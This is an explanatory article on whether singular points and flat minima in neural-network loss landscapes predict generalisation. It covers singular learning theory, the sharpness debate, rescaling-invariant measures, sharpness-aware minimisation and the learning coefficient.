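# Do singular points in neural loss landscapes predict better generalisation?

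## What does it mean for loss valleys to meet at a singular point?

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that studies models in which many different parameter settings give the same predictions. Neural networks are the best-known example. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe founded the theory, and since about 2020 machine-learning researchers have applied it to the old question of why a network that fits its training examples usually does well on other examples too. The weight settings that fit best form valleys in the loss landscape, and these valleys sometimes cross or pinch together. A popular heuristic drawn from the theory is that a network near such a crossing should compute a simpler function and make fewer mistakes on new data.

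### Weights, loss and the minimum set

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label, using many adjustable numbers called weights. It multiplies and adds with the weights and passes the intermediate results through a fixed curve called the activation function. Two common choices are tanh, which flattens out at −1 and 1, and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The training loss is the average penalty for wrong outputs over a finite set of examples. Gradient descent lowers this loss by repeatedly moving the weights a small step downhill, and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a small random batch of examples. The population loss is the expected penalty on fresh data from the same distribution as the examples.

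A loss landscape represents loss as height, with a separate axis for each weight. The minimum set consists of all weight settings that reach the lowest loss. For a simple bowl, it is the single point at the bottom. For neural networks, it is often much larger, because many weight settings can produce the same function. The parameter-function map assigns to each weight setting the function the network computes. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, call the set of all settings that give the same function the fibre of that function. The loss is constant along a fibre, so where the fibre of a best-fitting function is a curve or a surface rather than separate points, the landscape has a valley with a level floor.

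Training loss and population loss have different minimum sets, which are easy to confuse. Levine (2026) recounts in *Math for AI Safety* that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labelling of n points in d dimensions, and that large networks reach zero training error even on random labels. So the minimum set of the training loss can contain functions that agree on the training examples but differ wildly elsewhere. Watanabe's geometry is about the population loss, where every point in the minimum set has, by definition, the same expected loss on fresh data.

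### A network with two weights

Loss valleys can cross even in a network with one hidden unit and two weights, such as f(x) = a·tanh(bx), which *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities* (Wei and Lau, 2023) uses as a toy case. Suppose the true function is zero, so the data are noise around zero. The network matches the true function whenever a = 0 or b = 0, so the minimum set consists of these two lines, which cross at the origin. The origin is the singular point because the set looks like a cross there at every magnification, whereas around any other point it looks like a straight line once you zoom in far enough.

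With squared-error loss, the height above the valley floor is

K(a, b) = ½ a² E[tanh²(bx)],

where E averages over the inputs. Near the origin tanh(bx) is almost bx, so K is close to ½ a²b² E[x²]. Take standard normal inputs. At the point a = 0, b = 1, the weight b can move freely, but a step of 0.1 in a raises the loss by about 0.002. At the origin each weight can move freely on its own, and a step of 0.1 in both at once raises the loss by only about 0.00005. The two weights still cannot move together for nothing, so the origin does not simply have two free directions where its neighbours have one. What changes is the rate of climb: along the diagonal the loss grows with the fourth power of the distance and not with the square. Degeneracy is the general name for this freedom to move while the loss stays almost unchanged, and the learning coefficient is the exponent that measures it.

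The word "singular" applies to models as well as to points. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) uses Watanabe's definition, in which a model is regular if different weights always give different predictions and its Fisher information matrix is positive definite, and singular otherwise. The matrix measures how strongly the predicted probabilities respond to small changes in the weights. For this matrix, positive definite is equivalent to invertible, and when it is not invertible, a small step in some direction has no first-order effect on the predictions. The two-weight network fails both conditions for being regular, since (a, b) and (−a, −b) give the same function and the matrix is not invertible anywhere on the two lines.

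Whether the minimum set has a singular *point* also depends on the data. If the true function is tanh(x) instead of zero, the minimum set shrinks to two isolated points, (1, 1) and (−1, −1). No valleys remain to cross, but the model is as singular as before. It still behaves unlike a regular model. Wei and Lau plotted the posterior, the probability distribution over weights given the data, and found it far from Gaussian even with 5,000 samples and true weights away from the singularity. The definition of a regular model varies, however. Watanabe's *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) defines regularity relative to a particular true distribution, requiring a single minimum with an invertible matrix of second derivatives there.

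A singular model can also have a smooth valley floor. Murfet and colleagues call a case "minimally singular" when the loss rises quadratically in some directions and is exactly flat in the rest. Meeting valleys are a good first picture of degeneracy, but they don't define it, because the shape of the floor doesn't determine how flat the loss is around it. The losses a²b² and a⁴b⁴ are minimised on the same two crossing lines, but a⁴b⁴ is much flatter around them. The loss w⁴ has one lowest point and no crossing, and is still more degenerate than w².

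### Where the flat directions come from

Some of a network's redundancy comes from its architecture and is present at every weight setting. Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with their connections, leaves the function unchanged. In a tanh network, so does flipping the sign of every weight into and out of a unit. These symmetries are discrete, so they create separate copies of each minimum but no flat directions. Ten hidden units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, each giving another copy. Multiplying the weights into a ReLU unit by a positive number c and dividing the weights out of it by c also leaves the function unchanged. Because c can vary continuously, this symmetry stretches each minimum into a connected set. Zhao and colleagues list similar continuous symmetries in normalisation layers and in the attention mechanism of transformers.

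How common degenerate weight settings are depends on the network. According to *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), degenerate settings, where the Fisher matrix is not invertible, form a set of measure zero, so a random draw would almost never hit one. This is true of the two-weight tanh network, where they fill two lines in a plane, but Murfet and colleagues show that in a feedforward ReLU network the matrix is degenerate at every nontrivial weight setting.

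Rescaling alone, however, does not make valleys cross. For the one-unit network a·ReLU(bx) and the true function 2·ReLU(x), the minimum set is the smooth curve ab = 2 with b positive. If the true function is 0 instead, the unit is not needed, and the minimum set becomes the two lines a = 0 and b = 0, which cross at the origin.

Redundancies of this other sort exist only at special weight settings. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, worked them out for tanh networks with one hidden layer. Almost all weight settings of these networks have only discrete equivalents, reached by swapping units and flipping signs. The exceptions are settings where a unit has a zero incoming or outgoing weight, or where two units have identical or negated incoming weights and biases. These are exactly the settings whose function a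 smaller network could compute, and all the settings equivalent to any one of them form a single connected set.

A network with two tanh units and no biases shows how that connection arises. Suppose the network computes a₁tanh(b₁x) + a₂tanh(b₂x) and the true function is α·tanh(βx), which needs only one unit. The first unit can match this function alone, with a₁ = α, b₁ = β and a₂ = 0. Then b₂ can take any value, which gives one line of minima. Alternatively, both units can have incoming weight β, with outgoing weights that satisfy a₁ + a₂ = α, which gives another line. The two lines meet where a₁ = α, a₂ = 0 and b₁ = b₂ = β. Moving along the second line from this point gradually shifts the outgoing weight from the first unit to the second, until a₁ = 0 and a₂ = α. The result is the starting network with its two units swapped, and the loss stays constant along the path.

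If two units have the same incoming weight and their outgoing weights sum to zero, their contributions cancel, so the shared incoming weight can also take any value without changing the network's output.

### What counts as generalisation

Generalisation here means performance on new data from the same distribution as the training data, not behaviour on unfamiliar kinds of input. Even in this sense, people use the word for different quantities that can disagree.

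Test error is a trained network's error on new data, and the generalisation gap is test error minus training error. A network with 0% training error and 5% test error has a gap of five percentage points. A network that guesses at random among ten equally common labels is wrong about 90% of the time on both sets, so it has almost no gap even though it is useless. We can therefore learn little about test error from a result about the gap unless we also know the training error.

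The Bayes generalisation error applies to Bayesian learning, which uses a distribution over weight settings instead of choosing one. The learner starts from a prior, a probability distribution over all weight settings, reweights each setting by the probability it gave the observed data, and predicts with the weighted average of their predictions. The Bayes generalisation error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and that averaged prediction, which is the average, over fresh data, of the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the predicted one. It is zero only when the two distributions agree.

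Wei and Lau point out that, up to a constant and a change of sign, this score is the expected version of the log-likelihood that practitioners routinely report on test sets. Here, though, it is applied to an average over the whole posterior, not to one trained network. This makes little difference in regular models once there is plenty of data, but Murfet and colleagues, citing Watanabe, note that in singular models a single best-fitting weight setting generally has a larger error than the Bayesian average.

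### Where the heuristic comes from

In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), a podcast interview, Murfet credits this mathematical theory to twenty years of work by Watanabe with students and collaborators. Conventional statistics assumed a single true parameter and an invertible Fisher matrix. Watanabe's work relaxes these assumptions. For example, his *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (2007) allows the set of true parameters to be a whole curve or surface with singularities.

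Hoogland (2023) gave a popular introduction to the theory in *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, posted in January on the forum LessWrong. Hoogland wrote, "Complex singularities make for simpler functions that generalize further." Hoogland found the symmetries that hold at every weight setting less interesting than idle units and cancelling weights, which can appear and disappear during training. In Hoogland's account, these let a large network behave like a smaller one when a smaller one is enough for the data.

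*My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (Skalse, 2023) is the source of the intersecting-valleys wording. It describes the points that the theory favours as "places where multiple valleys of low loss intersect", but disputes that they explain generalisation. Skalse's informal account subtracts one effective parameter for every valley through a point, so a ten-weight network has nine on a valley floor and eight where two floors cross. The two-weight network shows that this subtracts too much at a crossing, because its two free movements cannot be combined there.

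Hoogland is more cautious in the post than in its title. The post lists the doubtful link between Bayesian inference and SGD as a real objection, and Hoogland calls it the biggest source of doubt overall. Hoogland also concedes that the theory's "generalization error" is a somewhat contrived quantity and not what machine-learning practitioners normally mean by the phrase. Another objection is that the theory, as presented there, assumes that some weight setting reproduces the true distribution exactly, which never happens with real data.

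### Three claims under one slogan

In its narrow form, the heuristic is a theorem about Bayesian averages. Under stated conditions, as the amount of data grows, the learning coefficient determines the leading term of the Bayes generalisation error, and the posterior concentrates around the most degenerate of the equally good solutions. Levine (September 2026) gives the theorem in this form and leaves open whether gradient descent selects solutions in the same way.

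Most people who repeat the slogan have a more practical claim in mind, that of two trained networks with similar training loss, the one nearer to a more degenerate point will have lower test error. The theorem does not imply this. Networks in the minimum set of the population loss all have the same test loss, however much they differ in degeneracy. Degeneracy can therefore only predict differences in test loss between networks that compute different functions, such as different fits to the same finite training set. Experiments have to determine whether it ranks those networks correctly.

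On the most ambitious reading, singular learning theory explains why neural networks generalise at all. The published summary of a talk on *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* states without qualification that the theory explains generalisation through degeneracy in loss landscapes. Murfet, replying to Skalse in the comments, was more careful and distinguished how models with so many parameters can generalise well from why neural networks in fact do. Murfet thought the theory was close to settling the first question but far from settling the second, because its main theorems hold for all singular models, and an answer about neural networks would need some ingredient specific to them.

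## Do flat valleys generalise better than sharp ones?

Researchers ranked trained networks by the shape of the loss around them long before anyone applied singular learning theory to deep learning. At a flat minimum the loss rises slowly as the weights move away, and at a sharp minimum it rises fast. The usual measure of sharpness is curvature, the second derivative of the loss. For a network with many weights, the second derivatives form a matrix called the Hessian. Its eigenvalues give the curvature along its main directions, and its trace is their sum.

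Curvature and degeneracy are related but different quantities. The losses w⁴ and w⁶ both have zero curvature at their lowest point, but w⁶ is more degenerate. Evidence about flatness is therefore relevant to the intersecting-valleys heuristic but does not settle it.

### Why a flat minimum might help

In *Flat Minima*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) argued for flat minima on the grounds that their weights take fewer bits to describe. They defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight settings that all have small error and compute almost the same function. They drew a box around a solution, with a half-width along each axis, Δw, equal to how far that weight can move before the outputs change by more than a fixed tolerance. To specify the weight, you repeatedly halve its range of possible values, writing one bit each time, until the remaining interval fits inside the box.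 This takes about −log₂ Δw bits plus a constant, so a weight that tolerates an error of 0.1 needs about 6.6 fewer bits than one that tolerates only 0.001. Under the minimum description length principle, the best hypothesis is the one that gives the shortest total description of the data, so you would choose the flatter of two networks that fit equally well.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber built a training algorithm that looks for large boxes, and tested it on a noisy two-class problem where even a perfect classifier gets 9.27% of cases wrong. Ten ordinary networks had error rates 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that minimum. Ten networks with the same starting weights, trained by the new algorithm, were at most 0.25 points above it. The algorithm also switched off all but one of the hidden units, so the smaller network may explain as much of the gain as flatness does.

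A second argument for flat valleys is based on the slight difference in shape between the training loss and the loss on new data. Suppose the test loss is the training loss shifted sideways by a small distance d. At the bottom of a training valley with curvature h, the test loss is then ½hd² higher than the training loss. For d = 0.1, this difference is 0.005 when the curvature is 1 and 0.5 when it is 100. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) described this intuition in terms of sensitivity in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* and supported it with a sketch they called a "hypothetical illustration". The sketch is only an illustration, because new data can do more than shift the loss sideways. They can also raise it in a direction where the training loss is level.

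PAC-Bayes bounds turn the intuition into a theorem. You fix a prior distribution P over weights before seeing the data. After training you choose a second distribution Q, for example a Gaussian cloud around the trained weights. With m training examples, the following holds for every Q at once with probability at least 1 − δ:

KL(ê(Q) ‖ e(Q)) ≤ [KL(Q ‖ P) + log(m/δ)] / (m − 1)

Here ê(Q) is the average training error of networks drawn from the cloud, and e(Q) is their average error on new data. The left side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between these two error rates. On the right, KL(Q ‖ P) grows as the cloud gets narrower than the prior. A weight that stays as uncertain as the prior adds nothing to this term, while a weight whose standard deviation is a hundredth of the prior's adds about 4.1 (ignoring the distance between the two centres). *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*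 (2021) explains that training error around a flat minimum stays almost the same under fairly large perturbations. The cloud around such a minimum can therefore be wide and still have low training error.

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, started from weights found by SGD and then ran gradient descent on the bound itself to find the cloud of weights that gave the lowest bound. On a two-class version of the MNIST handwritten digits, their bounds on test error were between 16% and 22%. These were loose compared with the bound of about 3% estimated directly from held-out data, but earlier methods had guaranteed nothing for networks with so many more weights than examples.

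The theorem proves less than people often assume. It applies to a network that draws new weights from the cloud for each prediction, and its bound depends on the cloud's distance from the prior as well as its width. Because the bound is only an upper limit on error, it guarantees that a flat minimum near the prior generalises reasonably well, but it doesn't imply that a sharp minimum generalises badly.

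### The batch-size experiments

Much of the modern interest in flatness comes from experiments by Keskar and colleagues. They trained six networks with small batches of 256 examples and with large batches of a tenth of the training set, using five random starts for each. They stopped training when the loss stopped falling. They measured sharpness as the largest percentage rise in loss that a short search could find within a tiny box around the final weights.

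| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST digits | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT speech | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 images | 80.0% | 77.3% | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 images | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
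| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 images | 49.6% | 46.5% | 29.9 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 images | 63.1% | 57.8% | 12.8 | 422 |

In all six cases the large-batch network was both sharper and less accurate. Keskar and colleagues proposed that the noise in small batches pushes the weights out of sharp valleys, while large batches have too little noise to do so.

Larger increases in sharpness didn't always come with larger losses in accuracy. On CIFAR-10, sharpness increased about 107-fold in the deep network and about 25-fold in the shallow one, but the deep network lost less accuracy. Keskar and colleagues also tried to improve large-batch training with data augmentation and other remedies. These narrowed the accuracy gap but still led to relatively sharp minima, which is odd if sharpness caused the gap.

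Batch size also changes the number of weight updates, since a network trained on large batches gets fewer of them per pass through the data. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), a later study attributed the accuracy gap to this shortage and closed it by adjusting the number of updates. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) notes that Keskar and colleagues also observed small-batch training ending farther from the starting weights. The experiments therefore established a correlation between sharpness and test error, but that correlation has several possible causes.

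### Multiplying one layer by ten

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that curvature can change while the function stays exactly the same. Take the one-unit network a·ReLU(bx) again, with the true function 2·ReLU(x). For standard normal inputs and positive b, the squared-error loss is

L(a, b) = ¼ (ab − 2)²

and its valley floor is the curve ab = 2. Start at a = 2 and b = 1. The second derivative is 0.5 with respect to a and 2 with respect to b, so the Hessian's trace is 2.5. Now multiply the first layer by 10 and divide the second by 10, which gives b = 10 and a = 0.2. This rescaling leaves the function unchanged, but the second derivative with respect to a is now 50, a hundred times larger, and the one with respect to b is 0.02, a hundred times smaller. The trace has gone from 2.5 to 50.02. A step of 0.1 in a used to raise the loss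 by 0.0025 and now raises it by 0.25.

Larger ReLU networks behave the same way. Dinh and colleagues proved that any minimum with a non-zero Hessian has an equivalent minimum whose largest Hessian eigenvalue is as large as you like. In deep networks, many eigenvalues can grow at once. Keskar and colleagues' measure also fails when its search covers all weights. Shrinking the first layer to the size of the search radius brings a network whose first layer is zero into the search region. That network gives a constant output and usually has a high loss. Dinh and colleagues could not find a similar trick against the version that searches only a random subspace.

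Measuring flatness by volume runs into the opposite problem. Suppose you count all the connected weight settings whose loss is within some tolerance of the minimum. In the example they form a strip around the curve ab = 2. The strip gets thinner as b grows, but only in proportion to 1/b, so its total area is infinite. Dinh and colleagues proved that this happens at every minimum of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network with non-zero layers, which makes all of them equally flat. (The learning coefficient avoids the problem because it describes how fast a volume shrinks within a bounded region, not how big it is.)

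The objection refutes any claim that a sharp minimum must generalise badly, but it doesn't show that training produces such lopsided networks. Dinh and colleagues accept that, among the minima standard algorithms find, those that generalise well tend to be flatter. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) goes further and calls such counterexamples pathological.

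### Measures that survive rescaling

The natural reply is to measure curvature relative to the size of the weights. In the example, multiply the second derivative with respect to a by a². This gives 4 × 0.5 = 2 before the rescaling and 0.04 × 50 = 2 after it. Relative flatness, which Petzka and colleagues introduced in 2021, extends this to a whole layer:

κ = Σ ⟨wₛ, wₛ′⟩ · Tr(Hₛ,ₛ′)

The sum runs over all pairs of rows s and s′ of the layer's weight matrix, and Hₛ,ₛ′ is the block of second derivatives for that pair. Despite the name, a high value means a sharp minimum. The measure doesn't change when you rescale individual units.

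Another such measure is the Fisher–Rao norm, which Liang and colleagues proposed in 2019. It multiplies each weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight. Scaling a weight up by 10 scales its gradient down by 10, so the product doesn't change.

Both measures answer the layer-rescaling objection, but they still depend on some other choices of coordinates. Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) also note in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* that the link between relative flatness and generalisation assumes that small changes to a network's internal features don't change the correct label, and that the training features represent the whole distribution. If the second assumption is false, a flat network can still fail to generalise.

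There is a further catch for classifiers, where researchers usually compute relative flatness for the last layer. With two classes and one example, it comes to

κ = p(1 − p) · ‖h‖² · ‖w₁ − w₂‖²

where p is the predicted probability of the first class, h is the vector of features entering the last layer, and w₁ and w₂ are the weights for the two classes. The correct label appears nowhere in this formula. The factor p(1 − p) shrinks towards zero as the network becomes confident, whether it is right or wrong. If h points along w₁ − w₂, then a difference of 2 between the two class scores gives κ ≈ 0.42, and a difference of 10 gives κ ≈ 0.005. A comparison of relative flatness is therefore partly a comparison of how confident two networks are on the training data.

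### What the correlation studies found

The best-known large comparison is *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) by Jiang and colleagues. According to *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021), the comparison covered more than 40 complexity measures, and sharpness measures predicted generalisation best. The 2021 paper also reports a high correlation between sharpness and test accuracy in its own experiments.

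Later work was less favourable. In *Flat Minima and Generalization*, Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2026) cite several studies that caution against treating flatness as a universal predictor, including a 2023 study by Andriushchenko and colleagues. Han and colleagues reply that many such criticisms concern measures that change under rescaling, but they leave open how far the criticisms apply to relative flatness.

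Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, studied that question using rescaling-invariant measures. They trained networks in six ways, using ten random seeds. For each seed, all six used the same starting weights and data order. Weight decay pulls weights towards zero during training. Data augmentation trains on randomly rotated and cropped copies of the images. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is an optimiser meant to find flat minima. The table shows their results for ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10. Training accuracy is test accuracy plus the reported generalisation gap.

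| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Relative flatness (higher is sharper) | Fisher–Rao norm (higher is sharper) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100% | 72.0% | 34.6 | 0.032 |
| Weight decay | 100% | 72.1% | 59.8 | 0.065 |
| SAM | 100% | 79.4% | 75.1 | 0.107 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 100% | 80.2% | 88.8 | 0.127 |
| Augmentation | 99.0% | 88.6% | 2,903 | 3.94 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 97.7% | 90.8% | 4,971 | 5.57 |

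Of the six networks, the baseline was the flattest by both measures and performed the worst on new data.

The rows with augmentation are the hardest to interpret, although they look the most striking. Those networks had not completely fitted the training images, so they were probably less confident on them, and lower confidence alone can greatly raise relative flatness. The rows without augmentation are cleaner evidence because all four networks reached about 100% training accuracy. In these rows, SAM roughly doubled relative flatness and raised test accuracy by more than seven points, while weight decay made the minimum sharper with almost no effect on accuracy. These networks may still differ in confidence, since equal accuracy doesn't imply equal loss.

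Mason-Williams and colleagues argue that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function needed to fit the data. They support this with a toy problem in which a small network separates points on two concentric circles. As they moved the circles closer together, both measures rose because the boundary had to fit into a narrower gap, which requires more precise weights. Every network still classified all test points correctly.

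Mason-Williams and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with random labels. Relative flatness rose only from 33.7 to 47.1 as the share of random labels went from zero to 100%. By this measure, a network that has memorised random labels is about sixty times flatter than the augmented network, which classifies 88.6% of new images correctly. The Fisher–Rao norm orders these two networks correctly, at 283 for the memorising network and 3.94 for the augmented one. But they computed the norm on correctly labelled images, where a network trained on random labels has a high loss, so part of the difference presumably comes from its errors on those images rather than from the shape of the valley it trained in.

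Results were more mixed on TinyImageNet, a harder image dataset. SAM alone raised test accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7% and slightly lowered the Fisher–Rao norm. Mason-Williams and colleagues also warn about Simpson's paradox, in which a trend across pooled groups disappears or reverses within each group. Some combinations of batch size and learning rate gave flatter networks overall, but on CIFAR-10 regularisation made networks sharper within each combination. A high correlation across networks trained in many different ways can therefore reverse among the networks you would actually compare.

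### Is flatness necessary?

Han and colleagues trained networks away from flat regions to test whether changing flatness alone affects generalisation, which a correlation can't show. They began with grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later, often suddenly, starts to answer new ones correctly. In a small transformer learning modular arithmetic, relative flatness stayed high during memorisation and fell steeply near the point where test accuracy rose.

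Han and colleagues then subtracted a multiple of relative flatness from the training loss, so that training rewarded sharpness. When they kept this term throughout training, an image network on CIFAR-10 ended near 60% validation accuracy, compared with about 78% at best. On ImageNet-100, which has 100 image classes, a vision transformer reached about 38% instead of 43%. When they removed the term partway through training on CIFAR-10, the measure fell from about 2,210 to 1.9 and accuracy recovered. They conclude that relative flatness is "potentially necessary" for generalisation.

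That conclusion goes further than the results support. A network that classifies 60% of examples correctly across ten classes, where guessing gets 10%, has generalised a good deal without reaching a flat minimum. At most, the experiment shows that flatness is necessary for the best accuracy. Han and colleagues also acknowledge an asymmetry, since encouraging flatter minima doesn't improve generalisation much.

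The term they used raises a separate problem. Exact relative flatness is expensive to compute, so they used a simpler upper bound for the last layer:

B = ‖W‖² · ‖h‖² · (1 − ‖p‖²)

W is the matrix of last-layer weights and p is the list of predicted probabilities. Opazo (2026) points out in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* that this bound can take different values for classifiers that make identical predictions. A softmax classifier turns class scores into probabilities using only the differences between scores. Adding the same vector to the weights of every class shifts all scores equally, so the probabilities don't change. For example, suppose two classes have weights 1 and −1 and the single feature equals 1. Exact relative flatness and the bound are both 0.42. Adding 9 to each weight, to give 10 and 8, leaves the probabilities and exact relative flatness unchanged but raises the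 bound to 34.4.

This matters when the bound becomes part of the training loss, because equivalent networks then receive different updates. Opazo made 45 pairs of networks with practically identical predictions by shifting one network's weights until its bound was 100 times larger. After one training step with the bound in the loss, the predictions no longer matched in any pair. Among five fully trained image networks, at least one predicted probability differed by 0.99 or more within each pair. Pairs trained with a corrected bound, which first subtracts the average class weights, still had matching predictions almost to the limit of numerical precision.

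The shifts in that test were deliberately large. In ordinary trained image networks, the uncorrected bound was only about 10–12% above the corrected one at the start of training, so the flaw may not have distorted Han and colleagues' results as badly. Opazo's longer runs reproduced their main observation. On CIFAR-10, networks trained against the bound fell 10.6 percentage points behind on average, and their accuracy rose by 11.9 points after Opazo removed the term and made some scheduled changes to the optimiser. But the runs did not consistently show networks memorising first and generalising later. In a separate grokking test, Opazo used a shift that changed no predictions to keep the bound about 100 times higher, and grokking began at exactly the same step.

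The term could also hurt accuracy for a simpler reason. The factor 1 − ‖p‖² is largest when the network's predictions are least confident, so rewarding a high bound partly rewards low confidence. Han and colleagues mention that this conflicts with the ordinary training loss. Their intervention harms generalisation, but it changes confidence and weight size as well as curvature. Opazo leaves open whether exact relative flatness is necessary, which is right given the present evidence.

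### Flat because the data never tested it

Schliserman and colleagues proved that a flat minimum can generalise badly even when the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no separate valleys. A perfectly flat minimum of the training loss can have a large error on new data, while a sharp minimum of the same loss has the lowest possible error.

An older construction that Schliserman and colleagues build on shows why. Each example is a random string of zeros and ones, with one digit for each weight, and the loss on an example is half the sum of the squares of the weights whose digit is 1. The best setting has all weights at zero. With n examples and 2ⁿ weights, there is about a 63% chance that at least one digit was 0 in every training example. The training loss then doesn't depend on that weight, so a network could set it to 1, leave the rest at zero, and still have zero training loss. On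 new data the digit is 1 half the time, so the average loss is ¼. Schliserman and colleagues modified the loss so that this bad minimum is also surrounded by a ball of zero training loss.

The direction is flat because the training data contain no information about it, whereas the valley floor in the ReLU example is flat because moving along it doesn't change the function. We can't use the Hessian of the training loss to distinguish these two cases.

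The construction is extreme compared with real networks. With 20 examples it needs just over a million weights, and each further example doubles that number. The same loss also has flat minima that generalise well. The theorem therefore shows that flatness does not guarantee good generalisation, but it does not estimate how often flat minima generalise poorly in practice.

### Does sharpness-aware minimisation work by finding flatness?

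Foret and colleagues introduced sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) in 2021. At each step, SAM computes the gradient of the training loss and takes a trial step of fixed length r in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It computes the gradient again there and uses this second gradient to update the original weights. SAM aims to lower the highest loss within distance r of the weights, and so to end in a flat region. The 2021 paper on heavy-tailed noise cites SAM's better generalisation across various tasks as evidence that flatness matters.

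Some measurements fit this explanation. When Mason-Williams and colleagues used a very small radius of 0.0025, relative flatness improved from 34.6 to 22.3 and test accuracy rose from 72.0% to 73.3%. Adding SAM to augmentation on CIFAR-10 also raised test accuracy and reduced the average change in loss under small random perturbations of the weights from 0.19 to 0.13.

Larger radii gave larger gains in accuracy and sharper minima. At r = 0.05, accuracy was 79.4% and relative flatness rose to 75.1. At r = 0.25, accuracy reached 83.5% and relative flatness was near 4,900, but training accuracy dropped to about 93%, so lower confidence may again explain much of the increase in relative flatness. At r = 0.5, however, the network did worse than the baseline. If SAM worked by lowering relative flatness, its best results should not come from networks where relative flatness rose.

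Theoretical results support the same conclusion. Schliserman and colleagues proved that SAM can converge to a sharp minimum even when a perfectly flat one exists. Once the weights reach the edge of a level valley floor, the gradient is zero and SAM has no uphill direction to try, so nothing moves them towards the middle. A more computationally demanding version, which finds the true highest loss within the radius at each step, does reach a flat minimum when the radius suits the problem. But both versions can end with a large error on new data in cases where ordinary gradient descent generalises optimally. These are worst cases, with specially built losses and large step sizes, and they don't imply that SAM usually does worse. Schliserman and colleagues also describe 2023 work by Wen and colleagues on two-layer ReLU networks, which found settings where flat minima fail to generalise but SAM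 may still succeed.

A narrower version of the flatness explanation is still possible. Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that SAM makes networks robust in the particular directions it tests, even if they are sharper by broader measures. Their perturbation test can't confirm or rule this out, because it moved the weights by only 0.005 times SAM's radius, and in many directions rather than just the worst one. The evidence does rule out the simple account, in which SAM lowers curvature generally and the lower curvature improves accuracy.

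### When curvature is informative

Curvature is most useful for comparing networks that are otherwise similar. Mason-Williams and colleagues found a strong correlation between flatness and a small generalisation gap among networks trained without regularisation, but not among those trained with augmentation and SAM. Practitioners mostly need to choose between different training methods, where ranking by curvature can give the wrong order. Low curvature is a reasonable diagnostic within one training recipe, but it is a poor general predictor of test error and a weak explanation of it.

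Any attempt to rank networks by degeneracy faces the same difficulties. A fair test needs a measure that rescaling can't change. It also has to compare networks with the same training loss, since otherwise it may only detect differences in confidence. Finally, it has to account for directions in which the loss is flat only because the training set lacks examples that would change it. Watanabe's theory avoids this last problem by using the population loss, but experimenters have to measure degeneracy from a finite sample.

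## How is the degeneracy of a singular point measured?

To measure degeneracy at a minimum, you take the nearby weight settings whose loss is within a small tolerance of the minimum's loss and see how fast their volume shrinks as you reduce the tolerance. The volume shrinks more slowly at a degenerate point than at a nondegenerate one.

### The learning coefficient

Draw a small ball around a minimum w* of the population loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings in the ball whose loss is less than ε above the loss at w*. Watanabe proved that, as ε approaches zero,

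V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

where c is a positive constant. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient at w*, and *The Local Learning Coefficient* uses its title phrase for this local version. The multiplicity m is a whole number between 1 and the number of weights. When m = 1 the logarithm drops out, leaving a plain power of ε. A lower λ means that more low-loss volume remains at small tolerances, so the point is more degenerate.

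The formula requires the loss to be analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point. Tanh networks usually satisfy this, but ReLU networks may not, because their activation function has a kink. Averaging over inputs can remove the kink from the loss, as it did in the earlier example ¼(ab − 2)² with b positive.

The learning coefficient λ is also the number of extra bits needed to halve an error that is already small. If m = 1, halving ε multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ), so it takes λ more bits to pick out the smaller region. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber counted the bits needed at one fixed tolerance, whereas λ is the rate at which the count grows as the tolerance shrinks.

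### Curved directions and flatter ones

For the loss w₁² + w₂², the weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so λ = 1 and m = 1. In a regular model with d weights, the region is an ellipsoid whose width in every direction is proportional to √ε. Its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2, or half a bit per weight for each halving of the error.

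Curvature affects only the constant c. The loss 100w₁² + w₂² is much sharper than w₁² + w₂² and has a tenth of the low-loss area at every small tolerance, but λ is 1 for both. The learning coefficient therefore can't rank the minima of a regular model by sharpness.

In the minimally singular case, where every direction is either flat or quadratic, λ is half the number of non-flat directions. On the AXRP podcast, Murfet gave the example of a loss in ten variables that is the sum of only eight squares. Its minima form a two-dimensional plane, and λ = 8/2 = 4 at every point on it.

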